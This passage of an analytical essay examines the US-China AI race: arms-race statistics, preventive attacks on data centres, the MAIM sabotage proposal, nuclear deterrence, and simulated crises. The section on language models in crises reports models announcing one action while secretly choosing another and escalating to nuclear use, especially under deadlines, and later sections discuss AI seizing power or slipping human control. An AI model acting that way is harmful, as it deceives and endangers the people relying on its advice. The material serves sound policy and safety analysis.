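Developers could try to change their financial incentives. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent suggested that AI companies jointly own an insurance company. They would use it to police one another, set minimum standards and share safety research. Each company would then have a financial reason to care about the others' precautions, and a careless member could face higher premiums immediately instead of a catastrophe at some uncertain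 date. Insurance suits accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim can claim for the damage, but it could not compensate anyone for a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

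## Could the race lead to war?

The race could also end in a war between the United States and China. As each side arms, the other may grow more suspicious. A breakthrough on one side might tempt the other to attack first, and automated weapons leave people less time to stop a mistake. Researchers have almost two centuries of data on arms races, but nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so the case that an AI race could lead to one depends mostly on arguments and simulations.

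### Do arms races cause wars?

Robert Jervis, who set out the security dilemma, also explained how it can grow into a spiral. Leaders who arm for defence tend to assume that the rival knows their intentions are peaceful. When the rival arms in reply, the first side's leaders take this as a sign of aggression and buy more weapons. In his 1978 article, Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

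AI makes the second problem worse. Software that finds a rival's missile launchers could help a state stop an attack or begin one. Software is also hard to compare. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that a government can count a rival's aircraft and tanks, but may only be able to learn whose drone swarm has the better algorithms by fighting. War becomes more likely if both sides expect to win. The evidence is mixed on whether AI favours the attacker. Scharre noted that drones in Ukraine spot troops gathering for an assault, which has helped keep the front lines still.

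Political scientists have tried to measure how often arms races end in war. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace 1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 (82 percent) became wars, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

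Those figures are too stark. *Simple Tests for Arms Races War* (2025), a blog post for students of international relations, explains that the two world wars supply most of Wallace's evidence. He counted each pair of opposing states separately, so one war could appear many times. His index could also count a build-up by one state as a race between two, because it multiplied their growth rates. If one state's spending grows by 25 percent and the other's by 4 percent, the product is the same as when both grow by 10 percent.

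Diehl (1983), a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, corrected for these problems and re-examined disputes between 1816 and 1970. Only three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 percent), compared with ten of the 74 without a build-up (14 percent). A gap that small could easily be chance.

Susan Sample then tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. Her *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) found a positive link between arms races and war with every combination, and found that leaving out the most contested cases from the world wars made little difference. In one of her comparisons, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26 percent), against 17 of 204 without one (8 percent). The blog post adds a newer test on strategic rivals, using a measure of build-ups that its author is still refining. In that test, 20 of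 95 confrontations after a mutual build-up became wars (21 percent), against 180 of 2,229 without one (8 percent).

A dispute is roughly three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race, but most such disputes still end without war. In the newest data, nine in ten wars began without a mutual arms build-up.

The link between arms races and war may not be causal. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to test whether it is direct, indirect or spurious. States arm when they expect to fight, so a single dispute can lead to both an arms buildup and a war. John Vasquez, whose work the blog post draws on, treats arms races as one step toward war. In his account, the underlying dispute is usually over territory, and arming then deepens mistrust and strengthens the hawks on each side.

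The most obvious dispute that could lead to war between the United States and China is over Taiwan. It is decades older than the AI race, and ending the race would not settle it. But Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

These studies cover only disputes that have already started, so they leave out any that arming may have prevented. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without fighting each other directly, and many people credit their nuclear weapons for this. Still, Wallace's critics showed only that he had overstated the link between arms races and war, and they did not find that arms races bring peace.

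### Attacking before the rival succeeds

A government might also attack a rival's data centres to stop a breakthrough that threatened its nuclear forces. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the usual reasons for thinking such a war unlikely are weaker with AI. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but a lead in AI can change within weeks or months.

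American officials have considered attacking China over a new technology before. In 1963 and 1964 they discussed destroying its nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. President Lyndon Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack, even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres would be far more dangerous.

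Leaders' temptation to attack would depend on what they expect to lose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the premises behind the idea that China would try to stop an American superintelligence. The first is that Beijing expects the superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. A government that expects only to be a few years behind in software has much less reason to risk a war.

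Rendall and colleagues think many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that this makes a preventive war less likely. This disbelief can also make politicians careless about losing control of AI. Persuading them that superintelligence is near could therefore make them more cautious about building it, but also more willing to attack someone else who does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

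In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to make this fear stabilising. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to gaining sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference with a model's training, then move to overt cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others.

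The proposal is a change of tone for Wang, who had published the "AI War" advertisement two months earlier. He and his two co-authors argue that something like MAIM already exists because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on how serious each kind of attack is and by building data centres away from cities.

Sabotage does not always lead to war. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iran did not go to war over it, but it replaced the machines and went on enriching, so the attack only delayed its program. A state using sabotage to hold back a rival's AI would probably have to repeat it, risking retaliation each time.

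Some of the strongest criticism comes from researchers at RAND. One of them argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack".

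Under Cold War deterrence, a government would retaliate only after an unmistakable attack. MAIM requires it to act before any harm has happened, based on an estimate of a rival's progress. Analysts' estimates of the gap between the best public American and Chinese models differ by more than a few months, and a secret project would be harder to judge. The threat must be credible to stop anyone from racing, but then a mistaken report of a breakthrough could start the war it was meant to prevent. A credible threat would also give each side a reason to bury its data centres and hide its progress, which would make such mistakes more common.

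### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Most talk of a decisive strategic advantage assumes that superintelligence would protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes the fear of a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems, and quotes a comparison of the weapon's owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Nuclear powers deter one another by being able to retaliate after an attack, which is called a second-strike capability. They hide missiles in submarines and on lorries so that no enemy can destroy them all. AI that analysed enough sensor data might find these missiles, or guide a missile defence good enough to stop any that survived a first strike.

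James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts this in another chapter of the Perry World House volume. A disarming attack has to destroy nearly everything at once, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Suppose an attacker had to hit 100 launchers and had a 99 percent chance of hitting each one, independently of the rest. The chance of hitting all of them would be only 37 percent, and one surviving missile could destroy a city. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate its chance of success in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

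The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and choosing routes by coin toss, which a computer would lack the information to predict. If AI could find submarines anywhere in the oceans, China could put its missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities. Fearon suggests this would be possible, given how many drugs are smuggled across borders.

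Fearon's main example is North Korea. Its population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. An AI that made the United States much richer would not change this. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. In such a crisis, the side that cares more may win.

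If he is right, a country could survive coming second in the AI race and would have much less reason to attack a rival's data centres. The most useful precaution would then be to protect its own nuclear forces, which both Washington and Beijing could do without slowing their AI research.

Fearon's argument is weaker on how governments might behave while they are still afraid. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis. Fearon accepts that mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely cause of war than a planned attack, and that efforts to restore deterrence can create new dangers. For example, Russia is developing Poseidon, a self-steering, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. An extreme superintelligence might also have abilities that nobody has thought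 of. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but doubts that policy can usefully be based on unlimited hypothetical powers.

### Less time to decide

Machines already make some decisions in war because people are too slow. Since at least the 1980s, warships have carried defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically once the crew switches them on. Such systems make mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

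Scharre expects this kind of automation to spread over several decades until swarms of drones fight along a whole front. Commanders might then be like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but not to intervene in each move. He and Brundage worry about a "flash war", a military equivalent of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no similar authority over two armies that could halt a battle.

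The best-known example of a person overruling a machine is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more, and reported the warning as a false alarm. It had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off clouds. The introduction to the Rodriguez interview says that passing on the warning would almost certainly have triggered retaliation, but nobody can know that. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors could have waited for their radars to confirm the attack. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when they seriously feared an American strike.

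A modern AI might also notice that five missiles made no sense. But nobody could be sure of this beforehand, because there are no real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test it on. Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was meant to predict an American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they filled the system with worthless ones. A modern version could analyse such data much better and still reach the wrong conclusion.

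The Soviet Union also built a system for retaliating if its leaders were dead. Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", entered service in 1985. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. In the usual accounts, the final decision belonged to these junior officers, who would know almost nothing about what had happened.

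Perimeter arguably made war less likely. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less need to launch at the first warning, which might be false. A government that feared AI could find and kill its commanders might build something similar for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are falling further behind. If they are right, a leading country has reason to consider how far behind it wants its rivals to be.

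*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made such a statement together in November 2024. Such a promise would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, as Skynet does against Russia, but not the software used to inform a president whether an attack is under way or which responses are available.

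### What the two governments allow

Neither Washington nor Beijing rules out letting machines choose targets for non-nuclear weapons. The main American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, drafted in 2012 by a group that Scharre led. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that American officers often speak of keeping a human "in the loop", but this is not official policy. The update that Trump ordered in June 2026 could loosen or tighten the rules.

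China said at United Nations talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons very narrowly, as lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and can learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, and the definition excludes a drone that hunts for tanks by itself but has an off switch.

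In practice, the official Chinese and American positions both allow the autonomous weapons that each country's armed forces are most likely to buy. China's position sounds stricter, and Colonel Jiang's remark about *The Terminator* relied on that contrast. It is hard to say which side is more careful, because the Pentagon has published its directive while outsiders know much less about the Chinese military's internal rules.

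### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled openly over limits on military AI. In January Hegseth told officials to write contracts that allowed the military "any lawful use" of the AI it bought. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently and offered to help with research to make it more reliable.

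The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations the military might carry out. The principle behind this is serious, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but did not choose Amodei. However, the truth of Anthropic's point about reliability does not depend on whether an elected official makes it.

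On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to remove them. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms that might help a foreign adversary tamper with American systems. The same day OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

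Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's designation while the case continued. But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second law, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation. Anthropic could work with civilian agencies again but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

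The dispute showed that a company's refusal is a weak safeguard when a competitor is ready to take that company's place. It did not establish that the Pentagon was about to deploy autonomous weapons run by Claude. China had little to do with the legal question, but it is relevant to the Pentagon's wish for speed, because a general who expects the other side to automate will not want a supplier that can refuse during a war.

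### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to test what AI would recommend in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries over 14 turns. Each turn a model chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and some began arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and behave safely, so it is a poor guide to how a finished product would behave.

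*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

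At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of a full-scale nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it, in one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and a rule that Payne had included to represent accidents raised it to all-out war. The rule had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising a nuclear action by up to three steps.

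GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and used nuclear weapons in every such game. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one test may be dangerous when it expects to lose by a certain turn. This is one of the study's more useful findings, because real crises often have deadlines too.

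The headline figure of 95 percent is less informative because the game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. Escalating was therefore a reasonable way to win a game in which no real people would die. Safety training did not stop the models from following that incentive, but the result does not show how often they would recommend using nuclear weapons to a real government. Payne acknowledges that many of the finer comparisons are also uncertain because there were only 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

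Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, got a very different result by asking single questions. Their experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight American and Chinese models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

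Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its appearances in Payne's game, but in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in roughly a quarter of games of average length. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the opponent's behaviour, so neither figure measures a fixed willingness to start a nuclear war.

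The models' answers depended more on the country they were advising than on the country where they were made. Two Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek, chose nuclear threats or attacks most often, but another, Baidu's ERNIE, did so least often. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This could reflect bias in the training data or a reasonable view of the two states' different situations. Language can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

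None of these three experiments included human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with details of the scenario. People in a simulation know that nobody will die, so even this comparison cannot show whether models or people would do better in a real crisis.

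The most immediate concern is inconsistent advice, because armed forces already use language models for analysis. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would see one confident answer and couldn't know that the next might be different.

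## Would losing the race be worse than running it?

The most careful advocates of racing accept that a race makes accidents and war more likely. They argue that coming second would be worse, and that a country far enough ahead could take the time to be careful.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Once AI can do the work of scientists, he expects vast numbers of automated researchers to pack a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, roughly the advantage he thinks the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in that war. Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost between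 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

He expects China to compete hard once its leaders take AGI seriously. In a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could easily steal them. He also thought Chinese factories might well supply enough chips within a few years. Two years later, he seems to have overestimated Chinese chip production, since China still makes far fewer AI chips than it wants.

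Aschenbrenner most fears a dictatorship that never ends. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might one day refuse an order, but a robotic force built to obey one person would not. He prefers democracy because free societies can correct their mistakes, not because he believes American values are correct. He says he doesn't know what the right values are.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty "fanciful". In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side little. If both had scrapped everything, a side that cheated and had a few dozen could have dominated the other. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble total disarmament, because a few months of secret work might be decisive.

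That leaves a large lead as the main hope for safety. If America were two months ahead, it would have no time to spare, but with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of it by pausing for six months at a critical point, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. The racing model supports his argument, since the leader's safety grows with its lead when everyone's capability is public. Once it was clear that China could not win, America would offer it noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

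### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an "entente". A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, keep the necessary chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that joined. At best this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, objects that the strategy is against America's security interests, regardless of its ethics.

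In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped. But he argued that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, so if democracies refused to sell it chips and chipmaking machines, they would have a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that an American company had made the casings. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

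By September, Amodei wanted more than a slight moderation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He still supported the other half of the strategy and asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

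China's commerce ministry denounced the essay. Two days later, Leavy (2026) criticized the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defending Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei has since said that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubts such an agreement would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

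Beijing's reaction is easy to understand, since the plan gives America time to be cautious by holding China back. The plan doesn't require Beijing's consent, but the chip controls must work well enough to give America a lead that allows for a pause. Estimates of the American lead in models range from about three to eight months, so the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had in mind could use up most or all of it. America's advantage in chips is larger and might lengthen the lead later.

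### What has to be true

The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the rival will not stop, and that the winner can control what it builds.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first would be decisive. If AI capability were numbered in levels, they argue, a country might need to reach level 30 to dominate one at level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to expect that at some level a one-level lead would be enough. A leader whose rivals can copy its methods or steal its models may never get that far ahead. Aschenbrenner's own warnings about Chinese spies support this objection, and the risk of theft is why he wants the laboratories locked down first.

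A lasting lead is still hard to rule out. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a sharp critic of the race narrative, has written that AI might plausibly reach a stage where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely.

The premise about the rival is a prediction. There is little evidence that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence now, but it might do so if America paused and superintelligence seemed within reach. Similarly, American companies might stop under an agreement that bound everyone, even though they are trying to build superintelligence now.

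What matters most is whether the winner could control the AI, because winning without control would be no better than losing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps and finds that two of them largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could control it. One camp expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world, while the other expects humanity to lose control and probably die out. Amodei's view is somewhere between the two. He considers misalignment a real risk but not an inevitable or even probable one, and thinks careful work can overcome it.

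Making AI perfectly obedient would not be enough to prevent disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and only one involves an AI seizing power because its goals are wrong. An obedient AI could still serve a tyrant or provoke a preventive war. Rapid change could also weaken societies until they collapse, or people could gradually give up control.

Some arguments for speed have little to do with China. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how to make them safe, and AI may soon do much of that research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much safety research consists of testing for danger, and that a warning is useful only to a developer who can stop. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay would mean more deaths. That is a serious reason not to slow down needlessly, but the benefit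 to patients doesn't depend on which country finds a cure first.

### The Manhattan trap

Some critics accept the premises about the rival and the prize but argue that racing would still be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They use these assumptions to work out what a race would be like.

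If Chinese leaders expected an American superintelligence to neutralize their nuclear deterrent, attacking the project might seem safer to them than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this risk. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and America would have no reason to race either. America might keep the project secret, but enormous data centres and their power use are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then it must be close behind, and America would have no lead to use for safety work.

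Aschenbrenner's argument has a problem, because a long lead would give the United States room to be cautious but would also give China the most reason to attack. His proposed deal is meant to prevent an attack, but China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it with few consequences. If China stole American models, the lead would disappear, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force.

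The risk of losing control of an AI also grows with the military advantage it would provide. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap, because gradual improvement would give other countries time to respond. A sudden leap would leave engineers the least time to check that their methods of control still worked, and a machine able to defeat every army on Earth would be the most dangerous one to lose control of.

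A country that won the race and kept control of its AI might still lose the democracy it was trying to protect. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, leaving little room for Congress or the public to set limits. Amodei shares some of this worry. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most likely to use AI to seize power, but he ranks democracies with advanced AI second and puts AI companies, including his own, further down the list.

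The argument about control is persuasive but does not cover every case. A country with many times its rival's computing power might gain a decisive lead gradually. Katzke and Futerman answer that the rival would foresee this and could intervene. However, the rival might not dare to attack a nuclear power.

History also gives some reason to doubt that a decisive weapon must lead to war. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union did not attack the factories that made them, and the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet bomb, although a few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening to do so. This history also suggests that a country with a revolutionary weapon may not be able to impose its will on everyone, at least while it has only a few of them.

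A race can be dangerous and still be safer than staying out of it. Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours racing. Suppose American leaders think they have a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than one that nobody controls, the risk is 10 percent if they build and 20 percent if they hold back, so a government concerned only with its own survival would build.

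The calculation leaves out war and a coup at home. It also treats the 20 percent as fixed. If American restraint reduced China's chance of going ahead to below 10 percent, holding back would be safer.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a matter of trust

Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Critics describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use made-up scores to show the difference. Each pair in the table gives America's score and then China's.

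| What the two sides do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Only America races | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, America scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. America should therefore race in both cases, and so should China, so each scores 2 when both could have scored 3 by holding back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each side gains by breaking them.

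In the trust dilemma, if China holds back, America does best by holding back too, which scores 5 instead of the 3 it would get by racing. If China races, America does slightly better by racing. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable, and fear alone can keep two countries racing even though that is the worse outcome.

America does not have to trust China completely for restraint to be the better choice. Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. America's expected payoff is 5*q* if it holds back too, and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) if it races, so restraint is better when *q* is above one third. Katzke and Futerman score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a two-sided race at 1 and being left behind at 0. On these scores, restraint is better if America thinks the chance that China will hold back is above one in nine. This is why they argue that inspections could work even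 if they were far from perfect.

These low thresholds depend on the scores given to each outcome. Suppose someone agrees that mutual restraint is best, at 5, but rates winning alone at 4.5 and a two-sided race at 2. That person should hold back only if China is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. A hawk and a dove can therefore agree that the two countries are in a trust dilemma and still disagree about what to do.

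The gap between the countries also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a choice between racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to take full precautions. When the two states are nearly level and fear defeat more than losing control, both race. If they fear losing control enough, both pause. In between, the result may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races on. Amodei warned of that last outcome in January. The paper concludes that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but that it may grow as more people come to fear a loss of control.

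### Can talk of a race start one?

In a trust dilemma, a false belief about the other side can become true because people act on it. If American leaders announce that China is racing and that America must win, Chinese leaders have a reason to start racing. Americans can then point to China's effort as proof that they were right.

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* warned that talk of a race carries its own risks, separate from those of an actual race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found no support in Chinese rhetoric, investment or concentration of resources for the view that China was racing to AGI. He also argued that this view does harm even if nobody acts on it, because it creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments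 were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away models that a country in a real race would have kept secret. They warned that advocates of racing could make the race "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The mechanism is plausible, but the effects of talk are difficult to separate from the effects of actions. Beijing was already trying to make its own chips by 2014, when it set up its first national chip fund, and it intensified that effort after the United States imposed export controls in 2022. China's leaders also did not need to be told that they were in a race. Two professors who advised the government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that its leaders had experienced a kind of Sputnik moment the year before, when a Google DeepMind program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

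Past arms races offer a better test because historians know how they turned out.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had just taken over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and stopped selling their ore.

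Germany started a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided a bomb would come too late to affect the war. They spent about 8 million Reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million, while the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a working reactor in December 1942. The Germans were still trying to get one to work in a cave at Haigerloch when the war ended in 1945.

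So America was racing a rival that had nearly dropped out. Starting the project was still justifiable, because nobody in Washington could have known this in 1939 or 1942, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. It is harder to justify how little changed when the facts became clear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have resigned because there was no German bomb. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan and a stronger position towards the Soviet Union, and work continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first test.

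The race did not create a German bomb, so the self-fulfilling claim fails for the rival that Americans feared, but it fits the Soviet Union better. American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on fission to keep their results from the Germans. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed its absence from the journals, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme. Spies later passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually, but the American project showed that it could be done and how.

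### The missile gap

Fear of a missile gap took hold after Sputnik in October 1957. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In September 1961 they lowered their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The usual figure given today for that force is four. The United States already had several dozen intercontinental missiles at the time.

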